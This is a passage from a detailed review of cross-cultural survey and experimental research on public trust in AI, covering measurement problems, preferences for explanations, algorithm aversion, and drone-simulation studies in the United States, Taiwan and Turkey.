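where trust is the person's real but unobserved trust. The number τ is the question's starting point, the answer that a person with zero trust would give. The number λ is its slope, the amount by which the answer rises when trust rises by one point. (A full model adds random error, which averages out in a large sample.)

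Suppose people in countries A and B have the same average trust in a credit-scoring system, 6 out of 10. A researcher asks them to rate three statements from 0 to 10. In country A, the expected rating for every statement starts at 0 when trust is 0 and rises by 1 for each point of trust. In country B, the translator has used a word for "comfortable" in the third statement that also suggests laziness, which lowers that statement's starting point by 3.

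| Average answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | 6 | 6 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I am comfortable with the system deciding | 6 | 3 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 5 |

Country B appears one point less trusting, although the real levels are equal. The researcher can spot the fault by comparing people in the two countries who gave the same answers to the first two statements. If those in country B still score three points lower on the third, that statement does not measure trust the same way in both countries.

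Statisticians test for invariance in three stages. They first check that the same questions belong together in each country (configural invariance), then that the slopes are equal (metric invariance), and then that the starting points are equal (scalar invariance). Comparing levels of trust requires all three, but comparing the effect of a source of trust requires only the first two. A fixed error in the starting point cancels out of that second comparison, while a difference in slopes would still distort it.

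Even a successful test would not show whether people in country B had more trust or had added one point to all three answers out of politeness. The test also works by comparing questions with each other, so it can't be used when there is only one, as with Gallup's question about accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues used four statements to measure people's general readiness to trust others. Cronbach's alpha shows how closely the answers to such a set of statements go together, and values above about 0.7 usually count as acceptable. It was 0.72 in China and 0.26 in the United States. By the standard formula for four items, the two alphas correspond to average correlations between the statements of about 0.39 and 0.08. The American answers had so little in common that their sum hardly measures a single trait.

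This casts doubt on one of the study's main contrasts, the finding that readiness to trust helped explain the link between having been deceived and trust in physical AI among Chinese participants but not among Americans. A questionnaire that barely measures readiness to trust among Americans would produce the same pattern even if the psychology were identical in both countries. The ranking of AI against family and strangers does not have this particular problem because it does not use the faulty scale.

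### Response styles and translation

People also differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. Some tend to agree with any statement, some choose the ends of the scale, and others keep to the middle. Researchers call these habits response styles. If a style is more common in one country than in another, the results can look like a difference in opinion.

The habit of choosing the ends of a scale matters most when a pollster counts only strong answers, as Gallup does in its figure for trust. Suppose 40% of people in country A say they trust AI a lot, 20% moderately and 40% little, while the shares in country B are 20%, 60% and 20%. If "a lot" counts as 3, "moderately" as 2 and "little" as 1, both countries average 2. But a headline about strong trust would show country A at 40% and country B at 20%. The gap might reflect real disagreement among people in country A, or just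 a local habit of avoiding strong words in country B.

Pollsters can guard against some of these habits in how they ask questions. Gallup asked about each feeling separately, with yes or no answers, after people in test interviews objected to choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". Someone who says yes to everything will then report both positive and negative feelings, so this habit probably has little effect on the finding that positive feelings outnumber negative ones in 34 countries. It can still distort the ranking of countries by worry alone.

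Another remedy is to ask everyone to rate the same imaginary case, known as an anchoring vignette. Suppose people rate their trust in an imaginary system that misjudges 10 of every 100 loan applicants, and the average is 7 in country A and 5 in country B. People in both countries then give their own bank's system an average of 6. Despite the identical averages, people in country A trust their bank's system less than the imaginary one, while people in country B trust theirs more. The correction assumes that everyone pictures the same imaginary system, which a poor translation could prevent.

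Zhang and colleagues checked their translation with a common method, using two bilingual researchers and ChatGPT to translate it back into the original language and compare the two versions. This catches wrong words, but it cannot show that an example means the same thing to all participants. The study's instructions listed smart speakers as AI with a physical body, but gave Tmall Genie, a smart speaker made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of AI without one. Many Chinese participants would have known that the example did not fit, while many Americans would not have recognised the name.

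### Who answers the questions

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading national average if many people are never asked it. Gallup asks its questions about attitudes only of people who have heard of AI. That makes little difference in Singapore, where 96% have heard of it. In Malawi only 12% have, so a sample of 1,000 adults would leave about 120 people to answer. The margin of error for a group that size is about nine percentage points, compared with about three for the full sample. If half of the group trusted AI, Malawi would appear in a table at 50%, although the people who had heard of AI and trusted it would make up only 6% of its adults.

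Surveys that recruit online miss people without internet access, who are often poorer, older or rural. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, 70% of workers with high incomes said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% of those with middle incomes and 54% of those with low incomes. Suppose the same were true in a country where 10% of workers had high incomes, 30% had middle incomes and 60% had low ones. The true national figure would be 57%, but an online sample with 50% high-income, 30% middle-income and 20% low-income workers would put it at 64%. Two countries with the same true figure could differ this much in a survey only because internet access was more common in one of them.

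The academic samples vary even more. In the study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, the median participant was 19 in India and Indonesia but about 35 in Armenia and Spain. Almost three quarters of the Indian participants were men, while nearly all the Vietnamese participants were women. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, but no adjustment can make a sample of young social media users representative of Indonesia's population.

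### Countries and individuals

A pattern among countries may not hold among the people who live in them. Gallup's results provide an example. In seven wealthy Western countries, an average of 29% of people use AI every day, against 17% in the other 30 countries, and the Western countries are also the most worried. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that using AI makes people anxious. Within the United States and Canada, however, daily users are the least worried group, as the figures that Antipov reports show:

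| Share worried about AI | Use it daily | Use it less often | Have never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Both patterns can be true at once. Something about these countries, perhaps their news coverage or job markets, may make everybody more anxious, while people who use AI are still calmer than people in the same country who don't. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among countries.

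National averages are also a poor guide to individuals because opinions vary widely within countries. Among Americans who use AI daily, 45% trust its accuracy. That is 37 percentage points higher than among Americans who have never used it, and also higher than among adults in Gallup's median country. A company that assumed all its American customers distrust AI and all its Chinese customers trust it would be wrong about many of them.

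### A scale for three cultures, and a Western bias

One response to these problems is to design a questionnaire for several cultures from the start, as Chien and colleagues did for their experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They began with 110 items about both automation in general and a specific use of it. Starting with that many items means researchers can drop those that work differently in one of the countries and still have enough left to measure trust.

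This approach can discard useful items. An item that works in only one country may be badly translated, but it may also describe something that matters to trust only there. If Turkish participants judged a system largely by the honour of the company behind it, an item about honour might fail in the United States and be dropped from the questionnaire. The remaining items would allow a fair comparison of the part of trust that the three countries share. Success in three countries also does not show that the questionnaire would work in Nigeria or Brazil.

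Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, make a broader criticism of research on trust between people. For decades, international surveys have asked whether "most people can be trusted" or one needs to be very careful. Lin and Gelfand argue that this question measures a default belief that strangers mean well, a kind of trust typical of WEIRD societies. People elsewhere may trust others just as much, but only when they know them or when someone will punish cheating, so their answers to a question about strangers in general make them look distrustful.

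To test the idea, researchers combined five international datasets, three from surveys and two from experiments with money, each covering at least 35 countries. Trust in strangers was higher in countries with better institutions and in more individualist countries (an average correlation of 0.37 in both cases). It was only slightly higher in countries culturally similar to the United States (0.16). The results depended heavily on the measure. The correlation with institutional quality was 0.70 for the survey question about trusting most people, but only 0.14, and not significant, for an experiment in which people could cooperate at a risk to themselves.

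These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than Lin and Gelfand suggest, because an accurate question would produce much the same results as a biased one. Where courts work and officials are honest, strangers may really be safer to trust, and a good measure should reflect that. Lin and Gelfand also cite an experiment in which people trusted strangers more after experiencing institutions that deter corruption.

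This bias also cannot explain why Western countries look less trusting in polls about AI, because it should make them look more trusting. But the argument does apply to the wording of the questions. Someone might accept a credit score because a regulator inspects the lender, but not trust software without such supervision. If a pollster doesn't mention a regulator when asking whether he trusts AI, he may well say no. The poll will then record him as distrustful, even though supervision could earn his trust.

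### What a level of trust leaves out

A national figure like Gallup's reflects whatever reasons people already have for trusting AI. Chinese respondents may trust AI because it has worked well for them, because their government promotes it, or because they have seen few reports of failures. Each explanation implies a different outcome if a bank began to publish its error rates, but all three are consistent with the same level of trust.

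A high starting level of trust can also make a source of trust look weaker than it is. If 90% of people in a country already trust a system, an endorsement can add at most ten percentage points. The same endorsement could add thirty in a country that started at 40%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people in the first country don't care about endorsements, when trust there had little room to rise.

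The review by Biały and colleagues showed that few studies could compare the effect of a source across countries. One of the exceptions is the study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, who randomly varied which scenarios included a sentence about the algorithm's method and accuracy in all 20 countries. But their statistical model let country affect only the level of trust, not the effect of that sentence, so it gives a single estimate of the effect for all countries. They could in principle have estimated the effect separately for each country, but the estimate for Turkey would have been based on 13 people.

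## Whether people everywhere want an explanation

Most people say they want an explanation for a decision when a survey offers one, as in the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK survey. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and they may want different things from an explanation. A comparison between countries therefore has to specify the kind of explanation and, ideally, measure what people do when they don't get it.

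### Four kinds of explanation

A lender that rejects a loan applicant could explain the decision in four ways. Suppose its scoring system starts everyone at 700 points and approves anyone who ends up with at least 600.

| Kind of explanation | What the lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| What the system reacts to | Your three missed payments and your short credit history lowered your score. |
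| Its reasoning | You lost 40 points for each missed payment and 20 for the short history, which left you with 560. |
| A justification | Missed payments count heavily because people who have missed several often fail to repay new loans. |
| How to change the outcome | With one missed payment fewer, you would have had 600 points and received the loan. |

It is easy to explain the full reasoning of a short table of points like the one above. Many modern systems are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, so their developers can offer only a simplified approximation. Mostly they show people what the system reacts to. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) lists the usual forms of explanation, such as a picture that marks the parts of an image behind a diagnosis, or a score for the importance of each piece of data.

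A justification gives the reasons for a rule, which an explanation of how the rule works may leave out. An applicant can fully understand a rule and still object to it, as people did when they complained about losing SCHUFA points for moving house. A German study of software in public services, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, makes the same distinction. Someone who knows how a system decides may still not know why its designers built it that way or which values guided them.

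In this research, a counterfactual is a statement about what would have changed the outcome. It helps an applicant only if she can act on it. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years older" may be true, but she can do nothing about her age except wait.

### What people want explanations for

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues at Google and Ipsos held five 12-person workshops, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each three-hour workshop, participants discussed imaginary systems that diagnosed strokes, screened job applicants, scored credit or helped the police. Some systems were more accurate, while others offered explanations, appeals or outside oversight.

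Participants gave mostly practical reasons for wanting an explanation. It could reveal a mistake in their data or expose discrimination. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Others cared less about appealing than about doing better next time. A group in Germany worried that if every employer used the same unexplained system, a rejected applicant could send out a thousand applications and fail every time without learning why. Some participants also saw an explanation as a sign of respect, and one in Finland thought doctors might learn from a system's explanations.

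Participants also described cases where they could do without an explanation. Few wanted reasons for a parking fine when a photograph showed the car in the wrong place. One German saw no need to know how a system worked if it was right 19 times out of 20. An American chose the most accurate credit-scoring system, although it gave no reasons, because it still allowed an appeal to a person. This participant also doubted that a technical explanation would make sense.

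These answers fit the institutional account, which predicts that explanations matter most where people can use them to contest a decision. But the workshops cannot test that prediction. All four countries are rich and Western, and the researchers warn against using such small groups to compare countries. They also changed the voting procedure between workshops, so they did not report how many people preferred each system.

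### A route planner in three countries

The companion paper by Chien and colleagues on the United States, Taiwan and Turkey comes closer to a test. The researchers varied whether people could see what a system was reacting to, and counted how often they followed its advice. They recruited 120 students at one university in each country. In a computer simulation, each student guided five drones to their targets, kept them from colliding or entering danger zones, and identified enemy targets to attack.

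The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions, with about 30 students from each country in each:

- The control version gave no help with avoiding collisions.
- The highlighting version marked the place where two drones were about to come too close, and left the student to reroute them.
- The planner version offered to reroute a drone, but did not mark the conflict it was trying to avoid. The student could accept the new route unseen with one click, plot another by hand or do nothing.
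- The combined version marked the conflict and also offered a new route.

After 20 minutes of training, each student completed two ten-minute sessions and rated their trust after each one. The drones flew twice as fast in one session as in the other. Comparing the planner version with the combined version shows what changed when people could see the problem the planner was reacting to.

Hiding the conflict reduced trust. Students in all three countries gave the planner version lower ratings than the two versions with highlighting, taken together. But the countries differed in how often students accepted the proposed routes:

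| Average number of routes accepted | Conflict hidden | Conflict shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Turkey | 5.47 | 13.18 | 7.71 |
| Taiwan | 11.25 | 14.67 | 3.42 |

Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many routes as American or Turkish students when the planner hid the conflict, but acceptance no longer differed significantly by country when the planner showed it. Acceptance rose most among Turkish students, from only 22% to about three times that. This fits the prediction that an explanation should matter most in Turkey and least in Taiwan, although American and Turkish students did not differ significantly in how often they accepted routes overall.

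Taiwanese students, like the Americans, trusted the planner more when they could see the conflict, and the two groups gave similar trust ratings to both versions. The main difference between the groups was in reliance, which a questionnaire about trust would have missed. Most of the Taiwanese students' reliance on the planner did not depend on seeing the conflict.

The evidence for a difference between countries is weaker than the averages suggest. Chien and colleagues compared the countries separately for each version of the planner and found a significant difference for only one of the two. They did not report a direct test of whether the effect of showing the conflict differed between countries. Their calculations also appear to count each student's two sessions as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 30 people per group justifies.

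### Deference or something else

Chien and colleagues interpret the Taiwanese results as the deference to authority they had predicted for a face culture. They call it automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine too readily.

The link between trust and acceptance provides some evidence for this reading. If people follow advice out of deference, their private opinion of it should matter little. Among students who used the unexplained planner, trust ratings accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance in Turkey and 7% in the United States, while in Taiwan the link was not significant. However, the correlations were 0.44 in Turkey and 0.17 in Taiwan, and by a standard test, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

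A stronger test of deference would vary the authority behind the planner. Every student in this experiment used software from the same unnamed source, so nobody knows whether the Taiwanese students would have accepted fewer routes from a less authoritative one. They may have accepted the routes because they expected the software to work, rather than out of deference. Before the simulation began, they rated the performance of automated aids higher than the Turkish students did, and slightly higher than the Americans did, though the difference from the Americans was just short of significant. They also used computers more, averaging 30.5 hours a week, compared with about 25 for the Americans and 18 for the Turkish students. The groups' different fields of study could also have affected the results.

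The Taiwanese students also probably did not rely on the planner too much. The system's conflict detector gave a false alarm about 10% of the time, but the planner's new routes always avoided the danger. Accepting every proposal would have caused a few unnecessary detours but prevented all the damage from drones coming too close to each other. By that standard, the American and Turkish students relied on the unexplained planner too little. The same readiness to accept advice would have been harmful with a bad planner, which the experiment did not include.

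The result also may not extend to people who are the subject of a decision. The students were operators who could reject any proposal. The highlighting explained the planner, but it also showed them where the danger was, which helped them spot false alarms and plot their own routes. A loan applicant who learns why a bank rejected her gets no such control over the decision.

### Patients in 43 countries

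In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question asked patients to choose between two hypothetical AI systems for making a diagnosis. One had high accuracy and a "decision path" they could clearly understand, and the other had higher accuracy but a decision path nobody could understand. Of the 12,563 people who answered, 70.2% chose the understandable system.

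| Region | Share choosing the understandable system |
|---|---|
| South America | 80.8% |
| North America | 80.3% |
| Australia | 73.4% |
| Africa | 72.1% |
| Europe | 67.6% |
| Asia | 62.8% |

A clear majority of patients in every region chose the understandable system, which suggests that people outside the West also care about explanations. The share was similar in the Global North (the study's grouping of richer countries) and the Global South, at 70.6% and 69.4%.

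The differences between regions are much less informative. The low Asian figure can't safely be connected with the Taiwanese students' readiness to accept unexplained advice, because the Asian sample combines patients from countries as different as India, Japan and Vietnam. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, so the sample consists of whoever was there and willing to answer. About half the patients were in radiology departments, where people may be unusually aware of diagnostic technology. Answers also varied so much from hospital to hospital that Busch and colleagues say their data do not allow meaningful comparisons between countries.

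The question did not say who should be able to understand the decision path, which leaves some doubt about what the majority wanted. In answer to another question, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to make a diagnosis together, with the doctor making the final decision. Some of them may have chosen the understandable system so that their doctor could check it, rather than to read an explanation themselves. The researchers tested the questionnaire on patients in Berlin before translating it, so the test could not show whether "comprehensible" meant the same thing to patients answering in 26 languages.

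The question also didn't specify how much accuracy patients would give up. A patient might give up one correct diagnosis in a thousand for an explanation, but not one in five.

### How the method changes the answer

Studies that describe the choice in more detail have produced conflicting results even for neighbouring countries. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,027 Danish adults. Each chose 12 times between three versions of a hospital AI system and could reject all three. Whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision mattered most, with 46.8% of the weight. Explanation carried 27.3% and performance only 6.6%.

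These percentages depend on which versions of each feature the researchers offered. A feature's weight reflects the gap in appeal between its best and worst versions, as a share of the total for all features. Explanation ranged from none to one as good as a doctor could give, a gap in appeal of 1.94 points on the study's scale. Performance ranged only from as good as a doctor's to significantly better, a gap of 0.59 points.

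If Ploug and colleagues had included a system that was worse than a doctor, and people had rated it 2 points below the lowest existing version, the gap for performance would have grown to 2.59 points. Performance would then have outweighed explanation, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. The researchers left out such systems because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them. Their result therefore applies when a system already matches doctors, and it does not show that Danes would accept worse diagnoses in return for explanations.

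On the same scale, an explanation that fell short of a doctor's was worth 0.57 points more than no explanation, about as much as improving performance from a doctor's level to a significantly better one. Going from no explanation to one as good as a doctor's was worth more than three times as much. A hospital may therefore gain little from offering a vague explanation.

The German study seems to reach the opposite conclusion, since its participants were willing to give up transparency for fairly small gains in effectiveness. More than 3,000 people each made ten choices between systems that predicted burglaries or skin cancer. The systems differed in how many of every 100 real cases they caught, how transparent they were, how much say outsiders had in their design and what they cost. Transparency was worth about as much to participants as catching 4 more cases in every 100 when the systems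 caught between 5 and 15, and slightly more than 6 when they caught between 85 and 95.

The Danish and German studies tested different kinds of openness and different gaps in performance, so their results don't establish that Danes care more about explanations and Germans more about performance. In the German study, transparency meant that the organisation using the system could see how it generally worked, or that independent experts had tested it. Neither version gave the patient or the resident an explanation. The German respondents could also choose between systems that caught 5 burglaries in 100 and systems that caught 15, a far larger difference in performance than any the Danes saw.

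In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing from experts and discussing a question before they decide. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that UK jurors had to choose between more accurate and more explainable systems. Between 86% and 92% preferred accuracy in healthcare, but jurors preferred explanations in other areas, such as criminal justice.

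By contrast, most patients in the hospital survey took the explanation when they had to choose. One likely reason is the size of the trade-off. The patients saw only the words "high" and "higher", while the juries, as Woodruff and colleagues note, sometimes worked with deliberately exaggerated differences. Several days of evidence and discussion could also have changed the jurors' minds. Since the two studies differ in both respects, and in who took part, comparing them cannot show whether the trade-off or the discussion mattered more.

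The jurors' preference may have changed outside healthcare because decisions there need more justification. A participant in one of the German workshops argued that nearly everyone agrees that a hospital should save lives, while people disagree about how much power the police should have. Evidence that a system achieves its goal may be enough when people share that goal, but they have more reason to ask why it decides as it does when they don't. The German conjoint experiment gives this idea little support, however, since people weighed the features in much the same way for policing and for skin cancer.

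Accuracy can reduce the demand for an explanation without removing it. In a study that Hekler and Buettner cite, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained medical system that was right 90% of the time. When its accuracy rose above 98%, the figure fell to 57.8%. Participants who were uncomfortable with the system might still accept it, so even the higher figure does not show that they required an explanation.

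People who ask for explanations do not always trust a system more once they have them. Hekler and Buettner describe a review of ten studies of clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five of the studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or reduce trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

### Explaining people and explaining software

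Most studies of AI explanations cannot show whether people's responses differ between cultures, because few are known to include participants from outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and 2022, that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. Nearly half did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from WEIRD countries, 9 only from other countries and 11 from both. Even so, 75 of the 107 drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general. An earlier review by Okolo and colleagues, which Peters and Carman cite, found only three papers on explainable AI that involved communities in the Global South.

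Peters and Carman suspect that the usual explanations suit Western users best. Their argument starts from research on how people explain each other's behaviour, such as whether an observer blames a bank robbery on the robber's greed or his poverty. In the studies they cite, participants in the United States tended to explain an action by something inside the person, such as character, attitudes or beliefs. Participants in India, Korea, China and Saudi Arabia referred more often to the situation, including social rules and economic circumstances.

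Peters and Carman see a similar choice in explanations of software. Almost 89% of the 206 studies they reviewed tested explanations of what goes on inside a system, and some of these explanations described it as if it had a mind. Students using one learning program were told that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Peters and Carman suggest telling them instead that the exercise suited most other users at the same level. They expect that many people in collectivist societies would find the second type of explanation more satisfying and trustworthy, but none of the studies had compared the two.

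The psychological findings make this prediction worth testing but do not establish it. People may not think about software the way they think about a bank robber. Peters and Carman list a study in which participants from non-WEIRD countries stressed that a virtual assistant was artificial, while those from WEIRD countries stressed how human it seemed. Someone who sees a credit score as a calculation has little reason to explain it by character or social pressure.

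Internal and external explanations are also harder to tell apart for software than for people. Peters and Carman count a list of the most important data as an internal explanation, because it describes what drives the system's decision. But if the list shows that missed payments and a low income reduced an applicant's score, it also describes her situation. In another example, they propose replacing "the system thinks" with "the system's task is", which changes the wording more than the information. This may still affect trust, but a company could do it without redesigning anything.

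Even if the prediction is right, it concerns which explanation people prefer, not how much they need one. It gives no reason to think that Koreans would be happier than Americans without an explanation. Some other findings that Peters and Carman list suggest that people in Asia want more information. When explaining behaviour, Korean participants wanted more details about the context than Americans did. In unclear situations, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations, while Americans preferred simpler ones.

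One experiment could test both questions by showing people in Korea and the United States the same rejected loan application with an internal explanation, a situational one or none, chosen at random. If Peters and Carman are right, replacing the internal explanation with the situational one should raise trust more in Korea. If it makes the same difference in both countries, their inference is wrong, even if Koreans and Americans explain a robbery differently. Comparing these groups with the one given no explanation would show whether people in one country need explanations more.

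### AI job interviews in China and Pakistan

Dividing countries into individualist and collectivist can also hide differences within each group. In *AI-based interviews and applicant perceptions*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied two countries that they class as collectivist but differ in wealth and in people's experience of AI. They surveyed 225 job seekers in China and 213 in Pakistan, all of whom had recently done a video interview assessed by an AI system. Respondents described their experience of the interview, how transparent it was, how well it let them communicate and whether they still wanted the job.

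Zhao and colleagues report that AI interviews were associated with lower perceived transparency in both China and Pakistan, and more strongly in Pakistan. In both countries, the association was weaker among people who trusted AI more. They had predicted this kind of difference between the countries partly because people in China are used to AI in everyday services such as mobile payments, while Pakistani employers and job seekers put more value on meeting in person. If experience with AI is the main cause, the gap should narrow as AI interviews become more common in Pakistan.

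The study's design makes even its basic result hard to interpret. No group of respondents rated a human interview, although the study presents its findings as a comparison with human interviews. It measures the "AI-based interview" with ten statements about people's experience, one of which is that the system evaluated them fairly. If the other nine are equally favourable, a negative association with transparency would mean that people who thought better of their AI interview found it less transparent. That would be strange, and it would not show that AI interviews reduce transparency.

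The samples were also volunteers from four cities in each country, and the Pakistani respondents answered in English, which probably excluded many job seekers. Most importantly, nobody in the study received an explanation, so the study didn't test whether explanations increase trust. Pakistani applicants might find AI interviews harder to understand than Chinese applicants do, and still not trust them more after an employer explained how the system had scored their answers.

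## Track record and comparison with human experts

A bank that gives no reasons for its decisions can still offer evidence that its software is usually right. A loan officer who has used a credit score for ten years has seen this evidence firsthand as some borrowers repaid and others defaulted, but an applicant has to rely on the bank's claim that, say, 90 of every 100 predictions come true.

People can't learn from a published error rate alone how the software compares with the person who would otherwise decide. Suppose the software misjudges 10 of every 100 loan applicants in each of two countries. In country A, where human loan officers misjudge 5, replacing them would double the number of errors. In country B, where they misjudge 25, it would cut errors by more than half. If people know roughly how good their loan officers are, the same published error rate could reduce trust in the software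 in country A and increase it in country B, even without any difference in culture.

### Algorithm aversion

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. It also describes a softer form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which performs better. People with the first preference give up accuracy, while those with the second may just be cautious and could be persuaded by an algorithm's good track record.

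A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues is about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Researchers often cite it as proof that people avoid algorithms, but Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that it is not about how often people use algorithms in general. In their own six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

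Later results are also mixed. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people thought less of an assessment when it was attributed to an algorithm than when the same assessment was attributed to a human. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no such preference for humans when people evaluated answers to economic questions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depended heavily on the context.

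Researchers disagree partly because they define aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an aeroplane identification task that counted rejecting an algorithm's correct advice as aversion. The aversion rate was 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% at the military academy at West Point, and both groups made this mistake more often than they accepted wrong advice. But this measure also counts people as averse if they would have ignored a human adviser just as often.

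*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* offers one account of when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. It is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable people think AI is at each task, and how much the task calls for treating people as individuals. One version of the analysis split the tasks at the median of each rating. The table gives the average preference in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean a preference for AI and negative numbers mean a preference for humans.

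| | Less need for individual treatment | More need for individual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Capability was associated with a large shift towards AI in the first column and almost none in the second. A good track record may therefore do little to earn the trust of an applicant who thinks her circumstances are unusual, because a score that is right about most people could still be wrong about her. However, this compares different tasks, and results also varied a great deal among studies of the same kind of task. The coders' ratings can't show whether people in one country think AI is more capable than people in another do. The analysis tested four characteristics of countries (unemployment, income, higher education and internet use) but no cultural values.

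Antoniou distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they believe algorithms are less able than humans from those who dislike choosing an algorithm however able it is. A track record of accuracy can persuade the first group but gives the second no reason to change.

### A target finder in three countries

In the experiment by Chien and colleagues in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, people saw the software's track record for themselves. The 360 students who guided drones in the study of route planners also used target-finding software. Whenever a drone reached its destination, a picture appeared, and the student had to decide whether it showed a particular target. The software drew a box around any possible target and gave the picture a red border for a probable target, yellow for an uncertain one and green for none. Students then attacked the site or declared it safe, and learned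 at once whether they had been right.

Each student used one of two versions of the finder. In both, the red and green signals were right 80% of the time. The yellow signal was right 80% of the time in the reliable version and 20% in the unreliable one, so overall reliability was 80% in the first and 60% in the second. The researchers told all the students beforehand that the automation was fairly but not perfectly reliable.

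Students who used the reliable version trusted it more, by about a third of a standard deviation using the usual conversion from the published test result. Chien and colleagues conclude that reliability increases trust regardless of culture. However, their test combined students from all three countries, and they did not report whether the size of the effect differed by country.

The level of trust did differ. Before the simulation, students rated their trust in automation in general, on a scale from 1 to 5:

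| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well automation performs | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| How it works | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Its use in particular tasks | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

The order of the averages matches the prediction that people in dignity cultures trust quickly and people in honour cultures trust slowly. But Turkish students rated performance almost the same as Americans did. About three quarters of the gap between the two groups' averages came from ratings of how automation works, so evidence of accuracy alone may not close it.

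The effect of reliability on trust in the target finder itself may have varied by country. Americans trusted both versions more than Turkish students did. Taiwanese students trusted the reliable version more than Turkish students did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust of the unreliable one. Reliability may therefore have raised trust more in Taiwan than in Turkey, the opposite of what Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance predict. The pattern could also be due to chance, since two gaps of similar size can fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

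The experiment was too small to settle whether reliability affects trust differently across countries. With about 60 students per version in each country, the margin of error for a difference in effect between two countries is roughly half a standard deviation, which is larger than the average effect. Reliability could have raised trust by the average amount in one country and not at all in another, and the researchers might well have missed the difference.

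More experience with the finder may also have raised trust in some places. When the drones flew twice as fast, students made more decisions and so received more feedback. Taiwanese and Turkish students trusted the finder more in this session, while Americans did not. Chien and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback explains this. If so, first-hand evidence raised trust most among the groups that had started out less trusting. However, the faster session was also more demanding, which may have made people more grateful for help.

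### The group that trusted least also checked least

Before deciding, students could press a button and wait three seconds for a sharper picture. Chien and colleagues had predicted that Turkish students would use it more than Americans, because people in honour cultures are wary of betrayal and watch for it. They expected more checking in Taiwan too, because people in face cultures are used to monitoring. Turkish students in fact checked the least:

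| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures checked, reliable version | 47% | 55% | 41% |
| Pictures checked, unreliable version | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| Correct decisions, both versions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Followed a wrong suggestion after the first error | 33% | 34% | 45% |

This contradicts the prediction for honour cultures. The prediction for face cultures had only slightly more support, since Taiwanese students checked significantly more than American students when they had the reliable finder, but not overall. Checking was most useful with the less reliable finder, but American and Turkish students checked only slightly more with it, and Taiwanese students checked less.

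Low trust did not make Turkish students rely on the finder less. When it signalled a possible target, they agreed with it about as often as the other students did, but they attacked fewer real targets and accepted more false alarms than the Americans. Turkish students with the reliable version were right 78% of the time, slightly less than the 80% they would have achieved by following every suggestion.

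After the finder's first error, Turkish students were also the most likely to follow another wrong suggestion. Chien and colleagues had predicted that they would stop using the finder or take longer to trust it again, but 62% of Turkish students followed the next suggestion, compared with 65% in Taiwan and 56% in the United States. These differences were not statistically significant. The results measure reliance rather than trust, because students answered the trust questionnaire only at the end of each ten-minute session.

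Some of the gap between countries in over-reliance may come from which pictures followed the first error. Turkish students' over-reliance rate of 45% is the share of all their decisions after a first error in which they followed a wrong suggestion. The two versions of the finder were wrong only 30% of the time on average, so these students must have seen more wrong suggestions than usual.

Wariness of betrayal may not extend to software, but time pressure could also explain the result. Checking meant waiting while five drones kept moving. The Turkish students, who made the fewest correct decisions, may have found it harder to keep up, and might have skipped checks for that reason, whatever they thought of the finder. An experiment that paused the drones during each check would help separate the two explanations. If Turkish students then checked as often as Americans, time pressure would be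 the more likely cause.

The result also casts doubt on the common practice of treating a failure to check as a sign of trust. By that measure the Turkish students trusted the finder most, but their questionnaires showed the opposite.

### What people hear about humans and algorithms

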